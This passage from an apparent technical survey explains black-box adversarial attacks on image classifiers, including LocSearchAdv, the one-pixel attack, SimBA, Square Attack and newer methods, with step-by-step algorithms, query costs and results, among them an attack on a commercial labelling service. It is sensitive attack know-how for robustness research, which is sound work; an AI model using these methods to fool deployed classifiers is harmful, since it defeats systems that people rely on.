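4. Return to the current picture and multiply the colour values of those $t$ pixels by a smaller factor $r$.
5. Submit the new picture, and stop if the label is wrong.
6. Otherwise, take as the next candidates all pixels within $d$ rows and $d$ columns of the pixels just changed.

The search stops after at most $R$ rounds. Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan used $t = 5$, $d = 5$, $R = 150$ and $r = 1.5$, so the search could change at most 750 pixels. The *Score-based attacks* documentation page for the attack library Foolbox lists the same values as defaults, with $p = 10$.

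Step 3 of the printed pseudocode is backwards. It sorts the probes by true-class probability in descending order and takes the first $t$, which would select the pixels that help least. The accompanying text says that pixels causing a larger decrease are more useful, so the intended order is clearly ascending. A shorter 2017 version, Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan's *Simple Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks*, repeats the error. It also has the order backwards for targeted attacks, where the search should keep the pixels that raise the target class's probability most.

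The probe is a different perturbation from the final change, and it may use an impossible value because it is only used to rank the pixels. During the search, $p$ goes up when the probes leave the true-class probability near 1, and comes down when they push it below about 0.3. The change in step 4 must stay within the valid range, so a value that would leave at one end re-enters at the other. For example, if the range is −2 to 2, a bright value of 1.6 becomes 2.4 and wraps to −1.6, which is dark. A medium grey of 0.1 only moves to 0.15. The 2017 version uses wrapping instead of clipping because the result is closer to the original "in absolute sense". That can only refer to magnitude, because clipping would have moved the bright value by 0.4, while wrapping moves it by 3.2. Wrapping probably makes the attack stronger, since it turns some of the brightest pixels dark and some of the darkest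 bright.

The search probes five pixels one at a time with one perturbation, then changes all five together with another, and keeps the result without checking that step 4 lowered the probability. After the first round, the search is deterministic except when it breaks ties. LocSearchAdv is therefore a local search, but not the kind of random search that proposes a random change and keeps it only if the score improves. It leaves each changed pixel alone for the next 30 rounds so that it doesn't keep changing the same sensitive pixels.

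### What the search costs

On a 32 × 32 picture, the first round probes 102 pixels. Each later round probes the squares around five pixels. Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan put the maximum at $2d \times 2d \times t$, or 500 queries, but the ranges they define include both ends. Each square is therefore 11 × 11, and five squares hold up to 605 pixels. With one extra query per round to check the label, the ceiling for a full run is

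$$102 + 149 \times 605 + 150 = 90{,}397 \text{ queries.}$$

The actual number of queries is lower because the squares overlap and most successful runs end long before round 150. On the main CIFAR-10 network, a successful attack changed 3.75% of the pixels on average, which is about 38 pixels, or eight rounds. Eight rounds would take about 4,300 queries if the squares barely overlapped, and about 1,300 if the five pixels in each round were always side by side.

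Neither version of the paper reports query counts. The 2017 version says that the number of changed pixels bounds the average number of queries. This cannot be right, because the first round alone takes 102 queries to change five pixels. The number of queries in each later round does not grow with the size of the picture, but the number in the first round does. That round probes 10% of the pixels, which is about 5,000 for a 224 × 224 picture.

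### Results

Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan attacked the test sets of five datasets and compared the search with FGSM, which takes a single gradient step. Their networks were Network-in-Network (NiN) and several versions of VGG, both standard designs at the time. They trained the smaller networks with and without batch normalisation, a technique that rescales the signals between layers. The table gives some of the error rates, which also count pictures that the network got wrong before the attack.

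| Pictures and network | Error before attack | After LocSearchAdv | After FGSM | Pixels changed by LocSearchAdv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, NiN, batch norm. | 11.65% | 97.63% | 70.69% | 3.75% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG, batch norm. | 11.62% | 97.51% | 11.62% | 3.16% |
| CIFAR-10, NiN, no batch norm. | 16.54% | 97.89% | 93.67% | 3.24% |
| MNIST, NiN, batch norm. | 0.33% | 91.42% | 1.65% | 2.24% |
| STL10, NiN, no batch norm. | 35.47% | 52.65% | 87.16% | 1.17% |
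| STL10, VGG, no batch norm. | 43.91% | 59.38% | 91.36% | 1.09% |
| ImageNet, VGG CNN-S | 58.27% | 93.59% | 85.51% | 0.43% |
| ImageNet, VGG-19 | 46.40% | 72.07% | 85.05% | 0.55% |

On CIFAR-10, the search made the network misclassify nearly every picture. It also pushed the true class out of the network's top four guesses for most pictures, raising the top-four error from 1.84% to 60.00% by changing 7.27% of the pixels. Modified versions of the same network also misclassified between 25% and 43% of its adversarial examples.

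The results on larger pictures are mixed. On STL10 without batch normalisation, LocSearchAdv caused errors on only about 27% of the pictures that the networks had classified correctly, while FGSM caused errors on over 80%. On ImageNet, LocSearchAdv did better than FGSM on three smaller VGG networks but worse on VGG-19, the most accurate of the four, where it caused errors on 48% of the correctly classified pictures, compared with 72% for FGSM. ImageNet pictures are larger than STL10's, and the search did well on some of them, so picture size alone can't explain the mixed results. Three of the four ImageNet networks also got more than half the test pictures wrong before any attack.

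### Why FGSM is a weak comparison

Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan concluded that their search was more effective than FGSM and didn't need the network's weights. Most rows of the table support the claim about effectiveness, but only against a single FGSM step of one size. They tried several step sizes for FGSM, starting from 0.07, and chose 0.2 (1 for ImageNet) because it was the smallest at which FGSM became competitive. They report that larger steps tend to produce more errors.

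Some of the FGSM results also look suspect. FGSM caused no extra errors on any of the four VGG networks with batch normalisation, yet it raised the error of the same design without batch normalisation to 90.93% on CIFAR-10. On MNIST, FGSM raised NiN's error only to 1.65%, far below what Goodfellow and colleagues had reached on another network with a step of 0.25. Part of that gap probably comes from normalising the pixel values, since a step of 0.2 on normalised MNIST values usually equals about 0.06 on the 0-to-1 scale. LocSearchAdv did find errors in the batch-normalised VGG networks, so either the gradients FGSM used there were misleading or the test was faulty.

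A single gradient step can fail even on networks that are easy to fool. *Random Directional Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks* (Luo, Wu and colleagues, 2019) shows a picture of a frog that kept its label with over 90% confidence after FGSM steps of 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and the confidence was higher at 0.2 than at 0.05. On another picture, FGSM failed but a direction 36.1° away from FGSM's succeeded. Luo and colleagues found that direction by starting from the gradient and rotating it by random amounts, keeping the rotations that lowered confidence in the true class.

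Iterated gradient attacks are a much harder standard. *GreedyPixel* (Wang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested two of them on one CIFAR-10 network and three ImageNet networks at a budget of 4/255, and both attacks fooled each network on at least 99.9% of the images. These networks differ from those used in 2016, so the results don't show how well the same attacks would have worked then, but they make it doubtful that a search over pixels had any real advantage over a white-box attack.

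FGSM also had a cap on the size of each change, while LocSearchAdv had a cap on the number of pixels it could change. Both perturbations had an ℓ2 norm of roughly 11, although the average change per colour value was 0.04 for LocSearchAdv and 0.20 for FGSM. LocSearchAdv concentrated its change in 3.75% of the pixels, so each altered value moved by about 1.07. With the usual normalisation, that is about 70 of the 255 brightness steps, enough to leave visible specks.

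### Which pixels the search finds

A saliency map ranks pixels by how fast the true-class probability changes as each one changes. Computing one requires the gradient, so LocSearchAdv cannot use it. Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan computed the maps afterwards for ImageNet images and found that the top 10% of pixels contained more than 23% of the pixels the search had chosen, compared with the 10% expected by chance. They calculated that this overlap was 6.1 standard deviations above chance for a set of 200 pixels.

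That calculation treats the 200 pixels as independent draws, but the search tests pixels next to ones it has already changed, so the true significance is lower. Averaged over many pictures, the overlap is still more than twice the chance level, which is consistent with the probes recovering some gradient information. However, more than three-quarters of the chosen pixels fell outside the top tenth. The gradient describes the effect of very small changes, and a pixel that matters for those may not matter for a large one.

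Training on the search's own adversarial examples raised resistance to a new attack by only 1% to 2% on average. Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan attribute this to the examples being unlike the original data, but they give few details of the test. Newer results show that networks trained to resist small changes to every pixel can also remain vulnerable to large changes to a few, so robustness measured with one norm is a poor guide to robustness in another. Wang and colleagues tested three such networks on CIFAR-10 pictures. AutoAttack succeeded on 14% to 22% of the pictures at a budget of 4/255, while BruSLe, a sparse attack that could change ten pixels by any amount, succeeded on 57% to 76%.

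### One pixel, chosen by differential evolution

Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017), in *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, let the attacker change only one pixel, to any valid colour. The attacker chooses five numbers: the pixel's row and column, and its red, green and blue values. The attack needs the class probabilities but no gradients.

They searched with differential evolution, a method that keeps a population of candidate solutions. The population starts with 400 random pixels and colours. In each generation, every candidate gets a challenger built from three others:

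$$\text{challenger} = a + 0.5\,(b - c)$$

For example, if the three candidates are in columns 10, 20 and 14, the challenger is in column 13. The same formula sets its row and colours. The challenger replaces the old candidate if it gives the target class a higher probability or, in the ImageNet tests, the true class a lower one. A run lasts at most 100 generations, or about 40,000 queries. Successful attacks on the three CIFAR-10 networks took 12,400 to 20,000 queries on average, depending on the network.

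In the best-known result, altering one pixel was enough to change the label of 68% of CIFAR-10 pictures. That experiment used Kaggle's version of the test set, which contains blurred, rotated and otherwise damaged pictures, and it included pictures that the networks had already misclassified. When Su and colleagues used only correctly classified pictures from the original test set, altering one pixel changed the label of 22.60%, 35.20% and 31.40% of them for the three networks. On 105 ImageNet pictures, altering one pixel changed AlexNet's label 16.04% of the time.

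They also compared the method with random choice on the Kaggle pictures. Random pixels with random colours fooled the three networks on 49.70%, 41.72% and 15.57% of pictures, against 68.71%, 71.66% and 63.53% for differential evolution. It is unclear how fair this comparison was, because the paper says that random search had 100 tries per picture, but also that both methods had 80,000 evaluations. If random search had only 100 tries, much of the difference could come from the number of queries. Another useful baseline would be to try all 1,024 positions with each of the eight most extreme colours. This would take 8,192 queries, fewer than differential evolution needed on average, but would miss pixels that only work at intermediate colours.

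Changing one pixel is a small perturbation only in the number of pixels changed, since the average change on CIFAR-10 was 123 to 145 brightness steps per colour. *Attacking Convolutional Neural Network using Differential Evolution* (2018) reduced this to 19.39 steps by changing five pixels and scoring candidates partly by the size of the change. *Understanding the One-Pixel Attack* (2019) reports that a network vulnerable to the usual attacks may not be vulnerable to the one-pixel attack, and vice versa.

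### GreedyPixel

GreedyPixel returns to changing one pixel at a time, but limits how far each value may move. Wang and colleagues rank the pixels by the gradients of a substitute network, called a surrogate, and visit the pixels in that order. At each pixel they try all eight ways of moving its three colour values up or down by $\varepsilon$, and keep the best one if it lowers the margin computed from the target classifier's class scores. Otherwise they leave the pixel as it was. The attack stops as soon as the label is wrong.

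Unlike LocSearchAdv, this search tests the exact change it is about to make and rejects changes that don't help. But it needs more information than LocSearchAdv does. It uses the target's scores for the true class and the highest-scoring other class, plus a surrogate trained on similar pictures. At a budget of 4/255, it made a standard CIFAR-10 network misclassify all 1,000 test pictures, with an average of 1,997 queries, or about 250 pixels visited.

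The surrogate contributes less than the attack's design suggests, and the attack works nearly as well without it. With the pixels in random order, the attack still succeeded on every CIFAR-10 picture and took 2,220 queries. On ImageNet, with a limit of 20,000 queries, it fooled ResNet-50 on 54.9% of pictures with a random order, 60.0% with the surrogate's order, and 86.1% when the pixels were ranked by the target's own gradients. Most of the attack's success therefore comes from testing changes on the target.

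Wang and colleagues also state that after one full pass, no change to a single pixel can lower the margin. This is true for a linear classifier, but in a network the best change to one pixel can depend on the others, so a pixel visited early may be worth changing again later. For a network, the claim is guaranteed only after a full pass that changes no pixels.

Thirty participants looked at 50 attacked pictures from each dataset to see whether they could notice GreedyPixel's changes. When each change was limited to 4/255, the changes were invisible in 47 of the CIFAR-10 pictures and 49 of the ImageNet ones. With no limit, the attack needed far fewer queries (on CIFAR-10, it averaged 318 queries and changed about 40 pixels), but the changes were invisible in only 4 of the CIFAR-10 pictures and 20 of the ImageNet ones. LocSearchAdv changed about as many pixels on CIFAR-10, so people would probably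 have noticed many of its changes too.

The main difficulty is still with larger pictures. A full pass takes 8,192 queries on a CIFAR-10 picture and 401,408 on a 224 × 224 picture. With a limit of 20,000 queries, the search can visit only 2,500 of the larger picture's 50,176 pixels, which explains much of the drop to 60.0% on ResNet-50. When Wang and colleagues raised the limit to 400,000, the success rate reached 99.9%, with an average of 23,003 queries.

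## Random search with well-chosen steps

Changing one pixel at a time is slow on large pictures, so other black-box attacks change many pixels with every query. The attacker doesn't know in advance which combinations of changes will help, so they try random ones and use the classifier's scores to decide which to keep.

### Propose, test, keep

L. A. Rastrigin described the basic method, called random search, in 1963. Applied to a picture, it works as follows:

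1. Start from a current picture and record its margin.
2. Draw a random change.
3. Submit the current picture with the change added.
4. If the margin is lower, make the altered picture the current one. Otherwise, discard the change.
5. Repeat from step 2.

In Rastrigin's version, every change has the same length and points in a random direction. An attack with a perturbation budget also has to move each proposal back within the budget before submitting it.

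Random sampling, by contrast, draws each perturbation independently around the seed image, so it can't build on one that nearly succeeds. Suppose that, for a linear classifier on a 224 × 224 colour picture, one small step typically moves the margin by one unit, up or down. Random search keeps only the steps that lower the margin, so it lowers it by about 0.4 units per query, or 40 units after 100 queries. It will have kept about 50 steps, and because they are nearly at right angles to each other, together they are only about seven times as long as one step. If random sampling tried 100 perturbations of that combined length, the best would lower the margin by only about 18 units. After 10,000 queries, the same comparison gives about 4,000 units for random search and 270 for random sampling.

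Rastrigin's method doesn't specify how to draw the random changes, and most of the progress in black-box attacks has come from drawing them better.

### SimBA

Guo, Gardner and colleagues (2019), in *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, drew the changes from a fixed list of directions. Their attack, SimBA, uses an orthonormal basis, which is a set of directions of length 1, all at right angles to each other, that can be combined to make any picture. It also needs a step size $\eta$ (the paper calls it ε, but it is not the perturbation budget). The search repeats these steps until the label is wrong:

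1. Pick a random direction $q$ that the search has not used before.
2. Submit the current picture with $\eta q$ added, and keep the change if the probability of the true class falls.
3. If it doesn't fall, submit the picture with $\eta q$ subtracted, and keep that change if the probability falls.
4. If neither change helps, leave the picture as it was.

Guo and colleagues tested two bases. In the simpler one, each direction is one colour value of one pixel. The other comes from the discrete cosine transform, which represents a picture as a sum of waves. They started with only the lowest eighth of the frequencies, so each step made broad areas of the picture slightly lighter or darker, and they added higher frequencies if these ran out. In a test on the ImageNet network ResNet-50, adding or subtracting the direction lowered the true-class probability for 98% of the low-frequency directions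 but only 73% of the pixel directions. The low-frequency steps also tended to lower it more.

Because the directions are at right angles, the total change follows from Pythagoras' theorem. After $T$ steps, the perturbation $\delta_T$ satisfies

$$\|\delta_T\|_2 \le \eta\sqrt{T},$$

with equality if the search kept a change at every step. With a step size of 0.2, for example, 100 kept changes give an ℓ2 norm of 2, and 625 give a norm of 5.

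Guo and colleagues attacked ResNet-50 on 1,000 ImageNet pictures. The pixel version succeeded on 98.6% of them with an average of 1,665 queries, and the low-frequency version succeeded on 97.8% with an average of 1,283. The low-frequency perturbations were also smaller: their average ℓ2 norm was 3.06, compared with 3.98. But restricting the directions can rule out the perturbations that would work on a particular picture. In targeted attacks, the pixel version succeeded on every picture, while the low-frequency version failed on about 2.5% after 60,000 queries. Low frequencies gave no advantage on the much smaller CIFAR-10 pictures.

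SimBA also worked against Google's commercial image-labelling service. It removed the top three labels from about 70% of 50 pictures within 5,000 queries per picture, which cost $7.50 at Google's price at the time.

SimBA's main weakness is that it uses each direction only once. A step that helped early on may become useless or harmful as the image changes, but the search can't undo it.

### Estimating the gradient instead

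The main alternative to random search is to estimate the gradient from queries and then follow it, as a white-box attack would. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) still lists these as the two common approaches to score-based attacks. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Query-efficient Black-box Adversarial Examples*, used a method called natural evolution strategies (NES). It draws $m$ random noise vectors $u_i$, adds and subtracts a small multiple $\sigma$ of each, and compares the resulting values of the attacker's objective $F$:

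$$\nabla F(x) \approx \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{F(x+\sigma u_i)-F(x-\sigma u_i)}{2\sigma}\,u_i$$

Each pair of queries measures the slope along one random direction, and the average gives an approximate gradient for one step of PGD. In targeted attacks on Inception v3 with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05, this method succeeded on 99.2% of ImageNet pictures with an average of 24,780 queries. A later attack, Bandits, needs fewer queries because it reuses earlier gradient estimates and, as *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) explains, exploits correlations within images. Both attacks use queries to measure the slope before each step, while every query in random search tests a change that the attack could keep.

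### Square Attack, step by step

Square Attack, by Andriushchenko and colleagues, is the best-known random search for adversarial examples, and AutoAttack uses it as its black-box component. The ℓ∞ version starts by adding vertical stripes one pixel wide to the seed image. In each stripe, it raises or lowers each of the three colour values by the full budget $\varepsilon$, choosing the signs at random. Each round then goes as follows:

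1. Look up the side length $h$ of the square in a fixed schedule.
2. Choose a random position for an $h \times h$ square inside the picture.
3. For each colour channel, choose $+2\varepsilon$ or $-2\varepsilon$ at random and add it to every pixel in the square.
4. Clip every value to within $\varepsilon$ of the seed image and to the valid range from 0 to 1.
5. Submit the picture. Keep it if its margin is lower than the best so far, and otherwise go back to the previous one.

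The search stops when the label is wrong or the queries run out.

The change in step 3 is twice the budget because every value is already $\varepsilon$ above or below the seed. Adding $2\varepsilon$ to a lowered value moves it to $\varepsilon$ above the seed. A value that was already raised goes over the limit, and clipping returns it to its previous level. Each proposal therefore gives the whole square one of eight colour shifts, whatever was there before. Unlike SimBA, the search can revisit any part of the picture and reverse an earlier change.

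The squares shrink during the search, much as gradient methods reduce their step size. On ImageNet, the first square covers 5% of the picture, and with a limit of 10,000 queries the area halves at rounds 10, 50, 200, 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000. On a 224 × 224 picture, the side length falls from 50 pixels to 35, 25, 18, 13, 9, 6, 4 and 3. The starting area is the only setting the attacker has to choose, and it has little effect on the number of queries. On ResNet-50, the attack averaged fewer than 140 queries at every value that Andriushchenko and colleagues tried between 1.25% and 40%.

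In a simple example, a 4 × 4 greyscale picture has every pixel set to 0.5, the budget is 0.1, and the squares are two pixels wide. The classifier's margin is 0.7. It rises by the amount added to any pixel in the left half and falls by the amount added to any pixel in the right half. The attack starts with stripes that raise columns 1 and 3 to 0.6 and lower columns 2 and 4 to 0.4. Their effects cancel out, so the margin stays at 0.7.

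- The first proposal lowers the top-left square. The two pixels in column 1 drop from 0.6 to 0.4. The two in column 2 would drop to 0.2, but clipping returns them to 0.4. The margin falls by 0.4 to 0.3, so the search keeps the change.
- The second proposal lowers the top-right square. The two pixels in column 3 drop to 0.4, which raises the margin to 0.7. The search discards the change, and the margin is 0.3 again.
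- The third proposal raises the bottom-right square. The two pixels in column 4 rise from 0.4 to 0.6, and the margin falls to −0.1. The label is now wrong.

With + for a raised pixel and − for a lowered one, the perturbation has gone through three states:

$$\begin{pmatrix}+&-&+&-\\+&-&+&-\\+&-&+&-\\+&-&+&-\end{pmatrix}\;\rightarrow\;\begin{pmatrix}-&-&+&-\\-&-&+&-\\+&-&+&-\\+&-&+&-\end{pmatrix}\;\rightarrow\;\begin{pmatrix}-&-&+&-\\-&-&+&-\\+&-&+&+\\+&-&+&+\end{pmatrix}$$

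The best possible perturbation would lower the whole left half and raise the whole right half, giving a margin of −0.9. The search found an error after four queries, including the one for the stripes, and the perturbation it found had half the effect of the best one.

### Why full-budget changes and squares

All the perturbations within an ℓ∞ budget form a box in $d$ dimensions, called the ε-ball. At its corners, every value has changed by exactly $+\varepsilon$ or $-\varepsilon$. The successful perturbations that earlier attacks produced usually lay at or near a corner. For a linear classifier, the strongest perturbation must lie there, because if moving a value in one direction helps, moving it as far as the budget allows helps most. Square Attack stays at the corners, except where a pixel is so dark or bright that it reaches 0 or 1 first. It therefore only has to choose the sign of each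 change, not its size.

The square shape works well against convolutional networks, the standard image classifiers in 2020. Their first layer slides small filters over the picture, and each filter computes a weighted sum of the pixels beneath it. A perturbation can change that sum most if it covers every pixel under the filter. Andriushchenko and colleagues proved that, for a given number of changed pixels, the shape closest to a square completely covers the most filter positions. With 36 pixels and a 3 × 3 filter, a 6 × 6 square covers 16 positions, a 4 × 9 rectangle covers 14, a 3 × 12 rectangle covers 10, and a strip two pixels wide covers none.

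This argument only concerns the first layer, and the attack doesn't depend on an exact fit. It also fooled three networks with dilated convolutions, whose filters skip pixels. It succeeded on every picture, with average query counts from 48 to 86 across the networks.

Using one sign for the whole square helps for the same reason that aligned perturbations are stronger than noise. The gradient tends to be similar at neighbouring pixels. If it is constant across an $h \times h$ square, a single sign has about $h$ times the typical effect of independent random signs, or 50 times for a square 50 pixels wide. The sign is wrong half the time, but each wrong guess uses only one query.

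### What the convergence theorem covers

Andriushchenko and colleagues also proved that a kind of random search converges. Their theorem is about minimising a smooth function $g$, with no limit on the size of the perturbation. The random steps $\delta_t$ must average to zero and meet two conditions:

$$\mathbb{E}\|\delta_t\|_2^2 \le \gamma_t^2 C \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbb{E}\,|\langle \delta_t, v\rangle| \ge \tilde{C}\,\gamma_t\|v\|_2 \;\text{ for every direction } v.$$

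Here $\gamma_t$ is the step size, and $C$ and $\tilde{C}$ are positive constants. The condition on the left limits the length of the steps. The one on the right requires the steps to make some movement, on average, along every possible direction. If the step size is $\gamma/\sqrt{T}$ for a search of $T$ steps, then

$$\min_{t}\, \mathbb{E}\|\nabla g(x_t)\|_2 \le \frac{2}{\gamma \tilde{C}\sqrt{T}}\left(g(x_0)-\mathbb{E}\,g(x_{T+1})+\frac{\gamma^2 C L}{2}\right),$$

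where $L$ limits how fast the gradient can change. The proof relies on the acceptance rule. A step that makes things worse is discarded, so only the helpful steps count, and on average they lower $g$ as long as the slope is large compared with the curvature.

The right-hand side shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$, so a long enough search reaches a point where the gradient is close to zero. That point may be a local minimum where the margin is still positive, so even a search that meets all the conditions may not find an adversarial example.

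The final version of Square Attack does not meet these conditions. In a chequerboard direction $v$, +1 and −1 alternate from pixel to pixel. A 2 × 2 square with a single sign covers two of each, so their contributions cancel and the step does not move the image along $v$. (The paper's appendix defines the pattern as $(-1)^{kl}$ for row $k$ and column $l$, but the cancellation requires $(-1)^{k+l}$.) A variant that draws an independent sign for every value in the square does meet the condition. The theorem also omits the clipping step and requires a smooth network, which excludes the many networks built with ReLU, an activation function with a sharp corner at zero.

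### What each design choice contributes

Andriushchenko and colleagues tested the design choices separately on a normally trained ResNet-50, using 1,000 ImageNet images, a maximum ℓ∞ perturbation of 0.05 and a limit of 10,000 queries.

| Pixels changed in each step | Random signs | Starting pattern | Average queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered | One per value | Vertical stripes | 401 | 48 |
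| Scattered | One per colour | Vertical stripes | 339 | 53 |
| Square | One per value | Vertical stripes | 153 | 15 |
| Square | One for all colours | Vertical stripes | 129 | 18 |
| Rectangle | One per colour | Vertical stripes | 93 | 16 |
| Square | One per colour | Random noise | 91 | 26 |
| Square | One per colour | Vertical stripes | 73 | 11 |

Every version in the table fooled the network on every picture. At this budget, the acceptance rule was enough to find errors even with scattered pixels and random signs, and better steps reduced the average number of queries by a factor of about 5.5. Sharing a sign within each colour saved few queries when the pixels were scattered but halved the average for squares, as expected if only neighbouring pixels have similar gradients. The variant that meets the theorem's conditions averaged 153 queries, about twice as many as the final version. Chance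 had little effect on the averages. Across ten repeats of the final version, they had a mean of 72 queries and a standard deviation of 2.

The stripes alone can be enough to cause an error. On the network VGG-16, the median number of queries was one, so at least half the pictures were misclassified before the search changed any squares. This is consistent with the finding that random noise seldom causes errors, because each stripe shifts 224 pixels together, which leaves a picture with only 672 random signs instead of 150,528. Andriushchenko and colleagues also found that convolutional networks are particularly sensitive to this pattern.

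The budget of 0.05 is also fairly large, since it allows almost 13 brightness steps and produces visible changes. With a budget of 4/255, which made the changes imperceptible, the attack on ResNet-50 needed an average of 652 queries instead of 73 and failed on 0.3% of pictures. On Inception v3, it needed an average of 1,013 and failed on 5.4%.

### Comparison with other attacks in 2020

The table below gives the main ImageNet results, again with a limit of 10,000 queries. The three figures in each cell are for Inception v3, ResNet-50 and VGG-16, all normally trained. The SignHunter attack estimates only the signs of the gradient.

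| Attack | Budget | Failure rate | Average queries when successful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandits | ℓ∞, 0.05 | 3.4%, 1.4%, 2.0% | 957, 727, 394 |
| SignHunter | ℓ∞, 0.05 | 1.0%, 0.1%, 0.3% | 471, 129, 95 |
| Square Attack | ℓ∞, 0.05 | 0.3%, 0.0%, 0.0% | 197, 73, 31 |
| Bandits | ℓ2, 5 | 9.8%, 6.8%, 10.2% | 1,486, 939, 511 |
| SimBA, low-frequency | ℓ2, 5 | 35.5%, 12.7%, 7.9% | 651, 582, 452 |
| Square Attack | ℓ2, 5 | 7.1%, 0.7%, 0.8% | 1,100, 616, 377 |

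SimBA's failure rates are high because it cannot revise earlier steps. With a step size of 0.2, it uses up an ℓ2 budget of 5 after 625 kept changes, or roughly 900 queries, so the rest of the 10,000 queries are useless. Guo and colleagues reported a much higher success rate on ResNet-50 because they did not impose this limit. The ℓ2 version of Square Attack avoids the problem. In each round, it removes the perturbation from one square and uses the freed budget to strengthen another, so the total stays at the limit.

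SimBA's average query counts in the ℓ2 comparison are misleadingly low because they exclude the difficult images on which it failed. On the images where all three ℓ2 attacks succeeded, Square Attack needed 352, 287 and 217 queries, and SimBA needed 647, 563 and 421.

In targeted ℓ2 attacks on Inception v3, Square Attack failed on 33.5% of pictures, compared with 25.5% for SimBA and 24.5% for Bandits. In targeted ℓ∞ attacks, it succeeded on every picture, with an average of 4,584 queries. For these attacks, Andriushchenko and colleagues replaced the margin with cross-entropy, the loss that had performed worst in Carlini and Wagner's gradient-based search. They suspected that the margin worked badly because the strongest competitor to the target class kept changing, so successive steps undid one another.

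### Learning which steps to propose

Square Attack shrinks its squares on the same schedule for every picture and chooses all eight colour shifts equally often. In *Meta-Learning the Search Distribution of Black-Box Random Search Based Adversarial Attacks*, Yatsura, Metzen and Hein (2021) replaced both rules with small neural networks. One sets the size of each square and the other its colour, based on how many queries the attack has used and how often recent proposals have helped. They trained both networks with full access to one CIFAR-10 classifier, then used them in black-box attacks on other classifiers.

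On 16 CIFAR-10 models trained to resist attacks, robust accuracy after 500 queries was on average 4.29 percentage points lower with the learned search than with the better of two hand-designed schedules. The advantage fell to 1.63 points after 2,500 queries and 0.38 after 5,000, so learning mostly made the search faster and added little to the number of errors it eventually found. On an undefended ImageNet ResNet-50 with a perturbation budget of 0.05, 2.9% of pictures kept their correct label after 500 queries, compared with 8.8% for the original attack, and both figures reached zero by 5,000. The gain was larger for targeted attacks on the same network, where 12.1% of pictures resisted after 5,000 queries, compared with 34.4% for the original attack.

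Most of the improvement came from the choice of square size. The learned schedule keeps the squares large for longer when recent proposals have often succeeded. It makes sense to get the coarse pattern right before working on details, and a fixed schedule can't adjust to when that happens.

### Superpixels

*Superpixel Attack* (Oe, Yamamura and colleagues, 2025) replaces the squares with superpixels, which are compact groups of neighbouring pixels with similar colours. The search starts by raising every value by the full budget. It then flips the sign of the perturbation in one superpixel and one colour channel at a time, and keeps the flip unless it makes the margin worse. After trying every superpixel, it divides the picture into about four times as many superpixels.

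They compared it with four earlier attacks on 19 ImageNet models, most of them trained to resist attacks, with a budget of 4/255. After 1,000 queries, its success rate was on average 2.10 percentage points higher than the best earlier attack's on each model. On a standard ResNet-50, it reached 87.28%, compared with 84.64% for Square Attack. After 100 queries, however, SignHunter did better on that network, with 50.08% compared with 47.52%. All these rates include pictures that the models had misclassified before the attack, which raises every rate but doesn't affect the differences between them.

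Superpixel Attack changes both the shape of the regions and how the search moves through them, so the comparison doesn't show how much the superpixels contribute. In a separate test on a robust ResNet-18, Oe and colleagues varied only the regions, and compact regions with little colour variation worked best.

### Building a model from the answers

Random search uses each of the classifier's answers only to accept or reject one change. Two attacks from 2026 use past answers to predict which perturbations will work. *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision* (Krone, Hoemann and Hallerbach, 2026) introduces one of them, RIBA. For each picture, RIBA trains a tiny neural network, the critic, to predict how well a perturbation will do. A second component, the actor, stores an average and a spread for every value in the perturbation and draws new perturbations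 from them. After each query, RIBA updates the critic 40 times and the actor 120 times without further queries.

Krone and colleagues compared RIBA with the two older attacks, using a perturbation budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 0.05 on ImageNet. The vision transformer ViT-B/16 divides a picture into patches instead of sliding small filters over it.

| Network | SimBA, average / median queries | Square Attack, average / median | RIBA, average / median |
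|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 233 / 116 | 147 / 67 | 107 / 50 |
| Inception v3, ImageNet | 1,567 / 1,021 | 221 / 31 | 239 / 66 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 1,154 / 690 | 204 / 102 | 311 / 79 |

Square Attack and RIBA both succeeded on more than 99% of pictures for every network, while SimBA failed on 15.2% and 19.6% of the ImageNet pictures. RIBA was clearly better only on CIFAR-10, where Krone and colleagues had tuned its settings on the same ResNet-18. On the transformer, RIBA had a lower median query count than Square Attack but a higher average, so it was faster on a typical picture and slower on some difficult ones. On Inception v3, Square Attack was faster on most pictures, but on the hardest 5% for each attack, RIBA averaged 2,069 queries and Square Attack 2,779.

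Krone and colleagues suggest that Square Attack's stripes work less well on transformers because its designers chose them for convolutional networks. The medians of 31 and 102 fit that explanation, although the two networks also differ in other ways.

*GRAPE* (Suwandi and Yin, 2026) uses Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to all the answers so far and tracks how uncertain its predictions are. It first uses some queries to improve its estimate of the local gradient. It then chooses the direction with the largest expected decrease, assuming the direction leads downhill. Earlier methods chose the direction most likely to lead downhill, even if the slope was gentle. Suppose one direction has an estimated slope of −2 with an uncertainty of 1, and another has −0.2 with an uncertainty of 0.1. Both have a 97.7% chance of leading downhill, but the expected decrease is about 2.05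 for the first and 0.21 for the second.

Suwandi and Yin report that GRAPE was on average 5.4 times as fast as the baselines in black-box attacks. Because this figure is an average over several baselines, it doesn't show how GRAPE compares with Square Attack. In the 2020 tests, Square Attack's success rate was about 20 percentage points higher than that of an earlier Bayesian attack within the first 200 queries, where Bayesian methods were most competitive.

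### General-purpose optimisers

Standard optimisers can also be used without adapting them to images. Zarzecki and Arabas (2026), in *Large-scale Testing Global Optimization Methods with Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, tested seven against a small CIFAR-10 network and an ImageNet ResNet-18. The seven included a genetic algorithm and four versions of differential evolution, the method behind the one-pixel attack. Each optimiser kept a population of 500 perturbations for up to 500 generations, or about 250,000 queries.

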